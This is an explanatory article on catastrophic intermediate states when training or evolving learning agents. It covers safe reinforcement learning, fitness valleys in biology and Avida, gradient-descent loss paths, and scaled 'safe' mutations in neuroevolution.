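# Catastrophic intermediate states in the training and evolution of learning artificial agents

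## Three processes that change an agent, and what makes a stage on the way catastrophic

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a robot controller, a program that flies a model helicopter, or a language model that uses software tools. Engineers rarely write such a system in its final form. They grow, train or evolve it through many intermediate versions, each of which is itself an agent that may act well or badly. A catastrophic intermediate state is one in which something goes wrong that later, better versions cannot put right. The agent may have reached a design that cannot develop into a good one, entered a situation it cannot escape, or done damage while performing its task quite well. Researchers in reinforcement learning (where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error), evolutionary computation and robotics look for ways to reach a good final agent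 without passing through such states.

### A robot that learns to walk

The intermediate versions of a legged robot are easy to see as it learns. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a real robot learned to walk on several kinds of ground, taking about 20 minutes on each. At first it mostly shuffled and edged backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward but was unstable, and after fifteen it had a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

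Researchers usually describe such a robot's task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists its five parts: states, actions, a transition rule, a reward and a discount factor. The robot's state holds its joint angles, tilt and speed, and an action is a command to the leg motors. The transition rule represents the physics, giving the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward r is a number the robot receives at each step, for instance its forward speed. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward.

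A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes. Its return is the total reward that the agent can expect when it follows that rule:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over all possible episodes, where an episode is one attempt that begins in a starting posture and ends when the robot falls or time runs out.

A second number, the cost, measures harm at each step and is kept separate from the reward. For example, the robot might incur a cost of 1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. Adding up the cost in the same way as the reward gives J_c(π), which the designer can require to stay at or below a limit d. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical reason for this separation. A designer who includes falls in the reward has to guess how large the penalty should be. The robot learns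 to move dangerously if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and the designer cannot tell before training which penalty is right.

### Development, learning and modification

In development, the agent itself grows. The designer might lock a robot's knees at first and free them later, add units to its neural network, or lengthen its legs once it can balance. Each step changes what the policy has to control, so a policy that worked for the earlier body may not work for the next.

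In trial-and-error learning, experience changes the agent's policy while its body stays the same. The agent acts, collects reward and shifts towards the actions that earned it. It also has to explore by taking actions that do not look best on present information. One common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) points out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, which is a problem in dangerous environments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that exploration strategies which follow one coherent plan for a while could do more harm than random ones. For example, a robot that moves at random near the top of a staircase may well stay where it is,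 but one that walks towards the stairs for ten seconds goes over the edge.

In iterated modification, a person or program makes variants of an agent, tests them and keeps the ones that score well. The standard form is evolutionary search, in which the score is called fitness and determines which variants reproduce. García and Fernández describe how Martín H. and Lope won the helicopter-hovering task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition with an evolving population of neural networks. The winners put copies of several competent teacher policies into the first generation and restricted mutation and crossover (the mixing of two parents) so that offspring differed only slightly from the teachers. The population converged quickly on a near-optimal policy, and the method also limited damage to the helicopter as a by-product.

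The three processes carry different risks. Evolutionary search can keep the parent when a mutant fails, but it has to test every variant, including those it will discard, and on real hardware the damage happens during the test. Learning overwrites the policy, so the old one is lost unless someone has stored a copy. A robot whose legs have been lengthened may have no way to return to short ones. One process can also run inside another. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses searches that design new network architectures and learning algorithms. Some of the resulting agents then continue to learn, so a bad stage can arise in the search or in any of the learners it produces.

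### Failed designs, unrecoverable states and harmful versions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a crashed robotic vehicle or a serious medical error as well as society-scale disasters. An intermediate stage in an agent's development can be catastrophic in this sense for quite different reasons.

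A failed design is an intermediate version that cannot do its job or that further changes cannot improve. Suppose the designer lengthens a robot's legs without changing the motors. If the motors cannot lift the heavier frame, no policy will make the robot walk, and more training is wasted. Or suppose every available variant of a controller makes the robot fall immediately. They all score zero, so selection has no basis for preferring one over another. A run of lower-scoring designs that separates two better ones is called a fitness valley. In a simulator, a failed design wastes computing time. It ruins the project only if nobody kept an earlier version and the search cannot get from the failed design to a better one.

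An unrecoverable state is a situation in the environment from which no available action avoids the catastrophe, or from which the agent cannot return. A robot that has tipped past the edge of a staircase will fall whatever its motors do. García and Fernández give the example of a learning helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Some theoretical work rules out such states by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, but García and Fernández note that many risky tasks do not have it.

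Which states are unrecoverable depends on the equipment as well as the physics, even when a designer can compute them from a model. The robot in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) had a controller for standing up again, so a fall that broke nothing only interrupted the run. In *A Walk in the Park*, someone occasionally had to lift and reorient the robot. Without a stand-up controller or a helper, the same fall would end the run.

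Irreversibility alone does not make a state catastrophic. A robot cannot undo a weld on a frame, but the weld does no harm. Ray and colleagues object to safety rules that forbid every irreversible action, since such rules exclude good actions along with bad ones.

A harmful version of an agent does its task but causes damage outside it. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could still damage electrical sockets, walls and anything else the designer did not list. Similarly, a walking robot rewarded only for speed might learn a fast gait that gouges the floor.

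A failed design is a point in the space of designs, so one can describe the flaw in the long-legged robot without saying where the robot stands. An unrecoverable state is a point in the space of situations, and an agent with a sound design can end up in one. The difference matters for repair because restoring last week's version fixes a failed design but not a crashed helicopter. A harmful version is also a point in the space of designs, but the damage it has done to the world remains after someone replaces the version.

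Harmful versions are probably also the hardest to notice because, unlike failed designs, they get good scores. Selection will therefore keep and copy them unless there is a separate penalty for the damage.

### Judging the last version or the whole path

Suppose a process runs through K policies, π₁ to π_K, and for simplicity each is used for one episode. The obvious way to judge the process is by the performance of its last policy, J(π_K), such as how well the finished robot walks. The 2009 helicopter competition ranked entrants this way, by their performance after the learning phase. Judging by the endpoint is reasonable when training takes place inside a simulator. García and Fernández accept that the choice of exploration strategy hardly matters for safety if someone wants only a safe policy at the end and does not care how many dangerous situations occur during learning.

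Outside a simulator, failures by earlier versions of an agent have real consequences. *Grow Your Limits* (2023) notes that falls during training cause physical damage and lost time for walking robots. Where such harms add up, the natural measure of the path is the total cost of all the policies used, J_c(π₁) + J_c(π₂) + … + J_c(π_K). A cost limit, J_c(π) ≤ d, is still an endpoint criterion if it applies only to the final policy, π_K. Ray and colleagues stress that this condition picks out the acceptable policies without describing how to stay among them while learning.

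Some harms end everything at the first occurrence, and there the better measure is the chance of any catastrophe at all. Write p_k for the probability of a catastrophe in episode k, given that none has happened before. The chance of at least one over the whole run is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K).

Plaut and colleagues base their theory on this product, taken over steps instead of episodes, and apply it to the agent's actions during learning. The formula does not require the episodes to be independent, because each probability is conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

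If each training episode carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, however good the final policy would be. The chance passes 50% after 693 episodes. To hold the risk of the whole run to 1%, the designer would need a risk per episode of about one in a million.

Steady improvement does not necessarily make the run safe either. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1% per episode and halves after every 1,000 episodes, it is about two in a million per episode in the last thousand. An inspector who examined only the final policy would have good reason to approve it. The chance of a catastrophe at some point during the run is still 86%, and nearly all of that comes from the first few thousand episodes.

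Averages can mislead in a similar way. A learner that falls 100 times in its first 10,000 episodes and 1,000 times in its first million has cut its average from 1% to 0.1%, but its total number of falls has grown tenfold. The theory of online learning, in which an agent improves as it goes, usually allows this because it requires only that the average shortfall per step go to zero. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter requirement. They compare the agent with a mentor it can consult, and multiply each one's chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step to get its overall chance. The gap between the mentor's overall chance and the agent's must shrink to zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same product and also applies its requirement to the total rather than the average.

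Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty and when advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn if no catastrophe were possible, the agent can ask for help less and less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor.

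Measuring a path is harder than defining one. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return and cost, along with a cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. They admit that averaging over a very long run can hide a bad beginning, and that a run whose costs vary wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

An observer sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was, so even a clean record is weak evidence when catastrophes are rare. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a real robot trained for 45 minutes on an energy-saving gait and 29 minutes on a narrow one without falling, and fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. According to the paper, learning these skills without its protective policy would have damaged the robot. But even a robot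 that fell on average once every 15 minutes would have about a one in twenty chance of going 45 minutes without a fall, so we can't conclude from the count alone that the robot would be safe for thousands of hours.

### Where the question was posed

García and Fernández grouped scattered earlier work under the name "safe reinforcement learning" and defined the field by safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", their definition includes methods that protect only the finished policy. Eleven years later, Kushwaha and colleagues wrote "training and deployment" instead.

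A year after García and Fernández's survey, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in a list of five practical problems in AI safety. In their example, a cleaning robot may experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They listed damage such as a broken vase separately, because it comes from a wrong objective and would persist even if the robot learned perfectly, whereas the mop accident results from the learning process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, also covers the problem of building agents that respect safety constraints from the start of learning.

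Ecoffet and colleagues extended the question to the search for designs. They asked whether a search could find the good points in its space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, such as a controller that wrecks its robot, and what it would have to give up to do so with a given level of confidence. They proposed a simple benchmark, which is to discover as many new policies as possible without testing any that crash into a wall, but offered few confident recommendations beyond that. They think part of the difficulty is that the designer of an open-ended search sets the incentives and surroundings but does not specify the product. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance or constraints that suited an earlier stage may stop working as the system changes.

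## Why small changes can lead through designs that do not work

Evolutionary search usually makes small changes, because a large random change to a working design nearly always breaks it. Small changes can still lead into a fitness valley when improvements depend on one another. Much of the best evidence comes from biology and from self-copying computer programs, where researchers can rebuild the intermediate versions and measure them.

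### Fitness landscapes and connected paths

The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution in 1932 as movement over a landscape. Each point stands for a design, neighbouring points differ by one change, and height represents fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, so it tends to stop on a nearby peak even if a higher one lies across a valley. According to *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010), Wright's solution was that selection affects small groups less strongly, so one group might drift off its peak, climb a higher one and send out migrants that spread the better genes.

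Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, asked what must be true for evolution to avoid valleys altogether. He compared it to a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time and every intermediate word must mean something, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Each word stands for a protein and each letter for an amino acid, one of the units in the protein's chain. Suppose two changes together would improve a protein but either one alone would destroy its function. Mutants with a single change will appear, but selection will usually remove them before the second change arrives. Maynard Smith thought such double steps might happen occasionally but were probably too rare to matter.

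He also gave a condition for working proteins to be connected. Let N be the number of variants that one change can produce, and f the fraction of them that are at least as good as the present protein in some environment. If fN > 1, working proteins form a network that evolution can move through. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 single-change neighbours, since each position has 19 alternatives, but the genetic code allows only about 1,000 of them. So more than one neighbour in a thousand has to work. The fraction among all possible sequences can be far lower, because a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence. Short English words are well connected by single-letter changes, while eight-letter words form small, isolated groups.

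The same condition applies to a robot controller. A controller with 200 settings, each with ten possible values, has 1,800 single-change neighbours. A designer could try 1,000 of them in a simulator. If the robot walked at least as well with 50 of these as with the original, fN would be about 90. That would be good evidence that the search can keep moving through working controllers, but it wouldn't show that a path of working controllers leads to the one the designer wants. That controller may be isolated, as Maynard Smith found some four-letter words to be, such as ALSO and ALTO.

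### Changes that help only in combination

Geneticists use the term sign epistasis when a change helps or harms depending on which other changes are present. Consider a walking robot whose designer can lengthen the legs, fit stronger but heavier motors, or do both. The scores here are invented:

| | Standard motors | Stronger, heavier motors |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Long legs | 0.4 | 1.5 |

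Long legs alone overload the motors, and heavy motors alone slow the robot down. A search that accepts only improvements therefore stays at 1.0 and never finds the robot that scores 1.5. If heavy motors alone had raised the score to 1.1, there would be no valley, because the search could fit the motors first and lengthen the legs afterwards, though the opposite order would still fail.

Five mutations in a bacterial enzyme together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold, and they can occur in 120 different orders. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of these mutations, put them into bacteria and measured how much of the drug each strain could withstand. Assuming that a mutation spreads only if it increases resistance, they found that evolution could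 not follow 102 of the 120 orders, because each included at least one step that left resistance unchanged or lowered it.

The 18 remaining orders were not equally likely. If every helpful mutation had the same chance of spreading, half of all evolutionary runs would follow four of these orders. Under the more realistic assumption that mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, half would follow only two.

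For example, the mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but less stable. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but slightly worse at breaking down the drug, so it has a negligible or negative effect on resistance in the original enzyme. Once G238S is present, however, adding M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre.

Evolution does not necessarily get stuck when one order of mutations is closed to it. Weinreich and colleagues found that every combination short of the best had at least one helpful mutation still available, so the landscape had a single peak. A search that tries each available change and keeps one that helps would reach the best combination. An order chosen at random in advance would have an 85% chance of including a useless or harmful step.

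The count also includes only direct paths, on which each of the five mutations happens once and stays. On an indirect path, a population may gain a mutation that it later loses or replaces. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports that such detours make adaptation easier in another protein, even though 19.7% of that protein's measured variants were lethal.

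### How often a population crosses a valley

Populations sometimes cross valleys, and we can estimate how often. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, studied this problem for cells on the way to cancer. In their model, all cells begin as type 0, which can mutate to type 1, which can mutate to type 2. A line of type 1 cells may take over the population or die out, but in either case it can produce a type 2 cell first. Biologists call it stochastic tunnelling when type 2 arises from a type 1 line that never took over.

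Let type 0 have fitness 1 and type 1 have fitness r, which is below 1 if there is a valley. Let u₁ and u₂ be the chances per birth of the first and second mutations. Let ρ be the chance that a type 2 individual's descendants take over instead of dying out through bad luck. About Nu₁ new type 1 lines arise in each generation. If each has a chance V of producing a successful type 2, the rate of crossing is

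rate = N × u₁ × V.

*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* builds its tunnelling rate from the same quantities.

To estimate V, count the births in a line of type 1 individuals. Each individual dies at rate 1 and reproduces at rate r, so a line that starts with one member has r/(1 − r) further births on average before it dies out. Each of those births has a chance u₂ρ of producing a successful type 2. When the intermediate is clearly worse than its parent, this gives

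V ≈ u₂ρ × r/(1 − r).

If the intermediate is as fit as its parent, its lineage can drift to a large size before it disappears, and V is about √(u₂ρ). For a neutral intermediate, *Tunneling in Spatial Moran Models* states its result for populations much larger than 1/√u₂ but much smaller than 1/u₁.

In a population of 10,000 where each mutation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per birth and ρ is one half, the average wait for a crossing is as follows.

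| Fitness of the intermediate | Further births in its line, on average | Average wait, in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no worse than the parent) | no fixed average | about 4,500 |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 220,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 million |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 18 million |
| 0 (lethal) | 0 | never |

The wait for the two changes to occur one after the other grows without limit as the intermediate approaches lethality, because a design that leaves no offspring cannot pass on the first change. If the intermediate is lethal, both changes must happen in the same birth. In this example, that would occur about once in 2 million generations, whatever the intermediate's fitness. When the intermediate is clearly worse, doubling the population halves the wait, and doubling both mutation rates cuts it to about a quarter.

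The estimate assumes that nearly all of the population is of one type at any time. *Stochastic tunneling and metastable states* (2014) notes that most earlier mathematical work made the same assumption. The estimate also leaves out the other route, in which the weaker intermediate takes over the population by luck. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* finds that this happens often in small populations, whereas tunnelling is the fastest route in populations of thousands or more. In the example above, where the intermediate has a fitness of 0.9, takeover is more likely than tunnelling only in populations of fewer than about 75 individuals.

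The two routes carry different risks for an engineer. During tunnelling, most of the population keeps the working design while a few short-lived variants have the weaker intermediate one. If the intermediate takes over, the whole population has the weaker design, and the better one is lost unless someone stored it.

### Programs that evolved through worse programs

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) observed valley crossings in Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. A program ran faster if it evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings.

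The reward for a function doubled with each additional basic operation it needed. NAND, one of the simplest functions, outputs 0 only where both inputs are 1, and performing it doubled a program's speed. EQU, the hardest, outputs 1 wherever the two inputs agree, and performing it multiplied the speed by 32. EQU needs at least five correctly connected NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions.

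After 100,000 time units, or nearly 16,000 generations of the original program, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. Because the software recorded every birth, the researchers could trace the winning line in each population back to its ancestor without a gap.

In one population studied in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th step on the winning line of descent, where a step is a birth at which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have been carried along by helpful mutations that followed soon after. Two cut fitness by more than half. One of these damaged the program's copying, and the next mutation repaired it. The other, at step 110, destroyed the ability to perform NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU.

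Lenski and colleagues tested whether the loss of NAND had preceded EQU only by coincidence. They reversed the mutation that caused the loss in the first program that could perform EQU, and the program could no longer perform it. The harmful mutation had been necessary for the new function, at least in that program.

The EQU mutation also destroyed a function called AND, whose reward had multiplied the program's speed by four. Going by the rewards alone, the two steps halved the program's speed and then multiplied it by eight, so it ended up about four times as fast as before.

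Only two individuals ever had the program from step 110. This roughly matches the estimate above, since a line at half the normal fitness has about one further birth. Avida also offered good conditions for a crossing. A particular substitution happened in about one copy in 10,000, so in a population of 3,600 one would expect roughly 0.4 crossings per run for any given pair of changes whose intermediate has half the normal fitness. With 100 robots and 100 generations at the same mutation rates, the chance of such a crossing would be about one in 13,000.

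The case was unusual but not unique among the populations. In five of the 23, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful when it appeared. Undoing that mutation removed EQU in three of the five, so those three origins depended on a step that was harmful at the time. The true number may be higher, because the researchers did not test every earlier harmful mutation this way.

A program could in principle have reached EQU with 16 mutations, but the lineages that did so took between 51 and 721 steps. Every parent of a first EQU program could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions, though no single function was common to all of these parents. In the case study, the first EQU program needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform EQU, and it also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions.

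The researchers then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, testing 36 different combinations with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% under the full rewards, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though those populations tried more different programs on average.

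When only the finished skill was rewarded, selection therefore had no intermediate steps to preserve. But partial rewards did not make every step an improvement. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 would have been harmful overall if EQU had not been rewarded, because they damaged other functions or slowed copying.

### What it costs to forbid harmful changes

*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) found that populations in Avida reached lower fitness in the long run when any variant worse than its parent was rejected. A designer might use this rule to avoid bad intermediate versions.

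Each treatment in Covert's 2010 thesis had 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, which ran for about 45,000 generations. Programs had a fixed length of 50 instructions, and each offspring had a 25% chance of carrying a single substitution. Before a mutant entered the population, a separate simulated processor ran it and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation belonged to a forbidden class, the software either restored the parent's program or drew new mutations until it found a permitted one.

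Both methods have side effects. Restoring the parent reduces the supply of new variants, and drawing another mutation raises the share of other kinds of mutation, including lethal ones. Covert therefore used both methods, along with versions that also replaced lethal mutations or tolerated fitness changes of less than 1%.

| Forbidden mutations | Number of treatments | Final fitness compared with unrestricted populations |
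|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | Lower in all five (P < 0.05 for each) |
| Neutral | 5 | Significantly lower in three; no significant difference in two (P = 0.11 and 0.38) |
| Harmful and neutral | 5 | Much lower in all five (P far below 0.001) |
| Lethal | 2 | No significant difference (P = 0.16) |

All five treatments without harmful mutations had effects in the same direction, so the side effects of any one method are unlikely to explain the result. Still, banning harmful mutations did not make high fitness impossible, since at least one population in each of these treatments did as well as the best unrestricted ones.

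Harmful mutations still rarely became useful. The 50 winning lines in the unrestricted populations contained 22,263 mutations, of which 1,746 were harmful when they appeared and 626 lowered fitness by more than 1%. Of these 626, 106 later became beneficial in combination with another mutation, and 36 of those were still in the winning program at the end. In a later account of the experiments, Covert also counts 36 such mutations and reports that 11 of them proved necessary for the population's continued evolution. He adds that nobody could have predicted which ones would turn out well. A designer therefore can't forbid only the harmful mutations that will never become useful.

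Covert and colleagues found that the long-term advantage of allowing harmful mutations shrank substantially or disappeared when they raised or lowered the mutation rate, but not when they let programs exchange parts of their code. Results from one setting of Avida therefore don't provide a reliable estimate of how much banning harmful mutations would hinder a search over robot controllers.

Screening out lethal mutations in Avida did not measurably reduce fitness, which is encouraging for safety. A lethal variant cannot reproduce, so it cannot lead to a better design. A robot designer could also reject controllers that make the robot fall immediately, if a simulator can identify them before they reach the hardware. Rejecting them is harmless to the search only if they would have left no offspring anyway. Some search methods deliberately soften mutations or store weak variants for later use,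 and in those a controller that makes the robot fall might still contribute to later designs.

### Routes of equal fitness

A population can sometimes get around a fitness valley by moving through a neutral network, which is a set of equally fit designs connected by single changes. Selection does not favour any of these designs, so the population spreads among them by chance. Each design has different neighbours, and one of those may be fitter.

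In the word game, suppose that WORE, GORE and GONE are equally good and GENE is better. Moving from GORE to GONE brings no gain, but it leaves GENE one letter away instead of two. A search that accepts only strict improvements would reject that move and never reach GENE.

Wright's picture of hills makes such routes easy to overlook because a valley on a two-dimensional map can completely surround a peak. A design with 1,800 neighbours can change in many more directions, so a path blocked in two of them may be open in a third. Adding parts to a robot creates more possible changes, but this doesn't help if they all make the robot fall.

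The Avida experiments suggest that neutral routes matter a good deal. In Lenski and colleagues' case study, 48 of the 111 steps to EQU were neutral, as were 132 of the 233 steps after it. Covert found signs that when neutral routes are closed, populations partly make up for the loss by crossing fitness valleys. In one treatment without neutral or nearly neutral mutations, the number of substantially harmful steps on the winning lineages roughly doubled, but the number of those steps that later became beneficial quadrupled, from 106 to 424. When he also prevented harmful mutations, fitness fell much further.

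Duplication is one source of neutral routes. Maynard Smith suggested that after an accidental duplication, one copy of a gene might pass through non-working forms while the other did the gene's job. Similarly, an engineer can run a robot on its old controller while a copy changes in a simulator. The copy can go through any number of useless versions without making the robot fall.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

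Most neural networks do not learn by random mutation. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce a loss, which measures its errors. If θ stands for all the weights, one step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If the loss is smooth, a small enough step downhill will reduce it, so the method can find an improvement without testing thousands of random variants. Since low loss corresponds to high fitness, the equivalent of a fitness valley is a ridge of high loss between two good networks.

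Such ridges exist even in tiny networks. Take a network with two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies it by an output weight a. If the first unit has w = 1 and a = 1, and the second has w = −1 and a = −1, the network outputs x. Swapping the two units gives a second network that also outputs x. But halfway along the straight line between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is 0 for every input.

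With a third unit, the two original units can swap roles while the network computes x correctly at every moment. The third unit starts with an output weight of zero, so it has no effect, and its w is set to 1. The first unit's output weight is then moved gradually to the third. Their contributions always add up to the same total, so the output stays at x. The first unit now has no effect, so its w can change from 1 to −1 without changing the output, and it then takes over from the second unit in the same gradual way. Finally, the second unit changes its w to 1 and takes over from the third.

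Large networks appear to have many such routes. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points. The loss rose sharply on the straight line between the two trained networks. They then fixed the ends of the line, put a bend in it and trained the position of the bend to lower the average loss along the path. They found simple curves on which the loss stayed low and accuracy was nearly constant. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths by a different method.

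These results weaken the comparison with isolated fitness peaks, since two separately trained networks that seem to be in different low-loss regions may be in the same connected region. They do not show that ordinary training stays on such paths. The researchers knew both endpoints before they searched for a path between them, whereas training uses only the current weights and the local slope. Training also starts from random weights, so early versions of a network usually perform badly even if all the good networks are connected.

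An agent can still behave unsafely at points along a path of low loss. The loss in these studies was an average over images, and two classifiers with the same average can fail on different images. An agent's errors also affect what happens to it next. If a small change to a robot's policy alters what it does at the top of a staircase, the robot may fall even if its average error over a set of recorded steps hardly changes.

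Many changes to a trained agent are not gradual. A designer who replaces a robot's motors, or a program that rewrites the code connecting a language model to its tools, changes the design in a single step. The gradient with respect to the network's weights does not show whether the new motors or code will work, so someone has to test the result, as with a mutation.

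## How evolutionary search is kept going when most changes break the design

If most mutations break an agent, the designer can make mutations less disruptive or limit how much each broken agent sets back the search. Both help the search find better designs, but neither by itself prevents harm, which depends on what the broken agents do during testing.

### Mutations scaled to their effect

Neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, usually mutates a network by adding a small random number to each weight. This works well for networks with tens or hundreds of weights. In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017), Lehman, Chen and colleagues argue that in a network with many thousands of weights, such a mutation will probably destroy what the network can already do. Some weights affect the output far more than others, so shrinking all the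 mutations enough to make the sensitive weights safe leaves the other weights almost unchanged.

Their solution is to divide each weight's mutation by an estimate of its sensitivity. While the parent performs its task, the software records I of the inputs it receives. For each recorded input xᵢ and each output yₖ, the software then calculates the gradient ∂yₖ/∂w, which is the rate at which the output changes with the weight w. The sensitivity of that weight is

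s(w) = √( Σₖ [ (1/I) Σᵢ |∂yₖ(xᵢ)/∂w| ]² ).

The inner sum averages the size of the effect over the recorded inputs, and the outer sum combines the outputs. If δ is the random change drawn for the weight, the offspring's weight is w + δ/s(w).

Lehman and colleagues illustrate this using a model with two weights, where y₀ = 100w₀x₀ and y₁ = 0.1w₁x₁. When both inputs are 1, the sensitivities of the outputs to their weights are 100 and 0.1. Suppose the random draw is 0.5 for both weights.

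| Mutation | Change in w₀ | Change in w₁ | Change in y₀ | Change in y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Shrunk as a whole | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Divided by sensitivity | 0.005 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle row shows a simpler method that the researchers also tested. It shrinks or enlarges the whole mutation until the outputs change by a chosen amount, so it needs no gradients. But the second weight then hardly moves, so the search has little chance of tuning it.

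The gradient of the output with respect to a weight shows only how strongly that weight affects the output, unlike the gradient of the loss in ordinary training, so selection is still needed to identify which mutations are improvements. The calculation uses recorded inputs and needs no further trials of the agent, which is useful if each trial wears out a robot.

The most direct evidence comes from applying 50 mutations of each kind to every network that had evolved to tell whether a string of four bits contained an odd number of ones. Mutations scaled by gradients preserved significantly more of the networks' performance than unscaled mutations did, even in networks that had evolved under unscaled mutation.

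In another experiment, a 16-layer network was evolved to steer a simulated wheeled robot through a maze. Only the formula above produced a solution in all 20 runs. After 60,000 trials it had produced significantly more solutions than unscaled mutation, but the difference was no longer significant after all 100,000, so the gain was mostly in speed.

The formula takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate gradient calculation for every recorded input. A version that needs less computation adds the gradients together before taking their size, so opposite effects cancel. In the two-weight model, inputs of 1 and −1 give gradients of 100 and −100 for w₀, which add up to zero, so the most sensitive weight appears to have no effect. The summed version did no better than unscaled mutation on the 16-layer network, but it clearly beat unscaled mutation on networks of 32 to 101 layers, the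 largest of which had about a million weights. Lehman and colleagues could not say which features of a task determine which version works best.

A "safe" mutation in this sense leaves the outputs much the same for the recorded inputs. It can still change what a robot does at the top of a staircase if the record contains no stairs. The method also makes abrupt changes in behaviour rarer, including any useful ones.

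### Parts that are stable on their own

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains the value of stable subassemblies with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

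Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker is adding one part. The average number of parts he must handle to complete an assembly of n parts is

(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p.

With p = 0.01, Tempus has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1,000) of finishing each watch he starts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but each attempt has a 90% chance of success. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the watchmaker builds ten modules of 100 parts and then joins them.

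| Method | Assemblies per watch | Parts handled per watch, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 parts in one run (Tempus) | 1 | about 2.3 million |
| Ten modules of 100 parts | 11 | about 1,740 |
| Subassemblies of ten at three levels (Hora) | 111 | about 1,170 |

Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast as Tempus. Simon calculated 4,000, but course notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that his answer is off by a factor of two. Simon counted about five parts per attempt for Hora, which is roughly how many Hora loses when interrupted, but most attempts succeed and use all ten parts. He did not take the figure seriously as an estimate for biology, and he thought his assumptions probably understated the advantage of stable parts.

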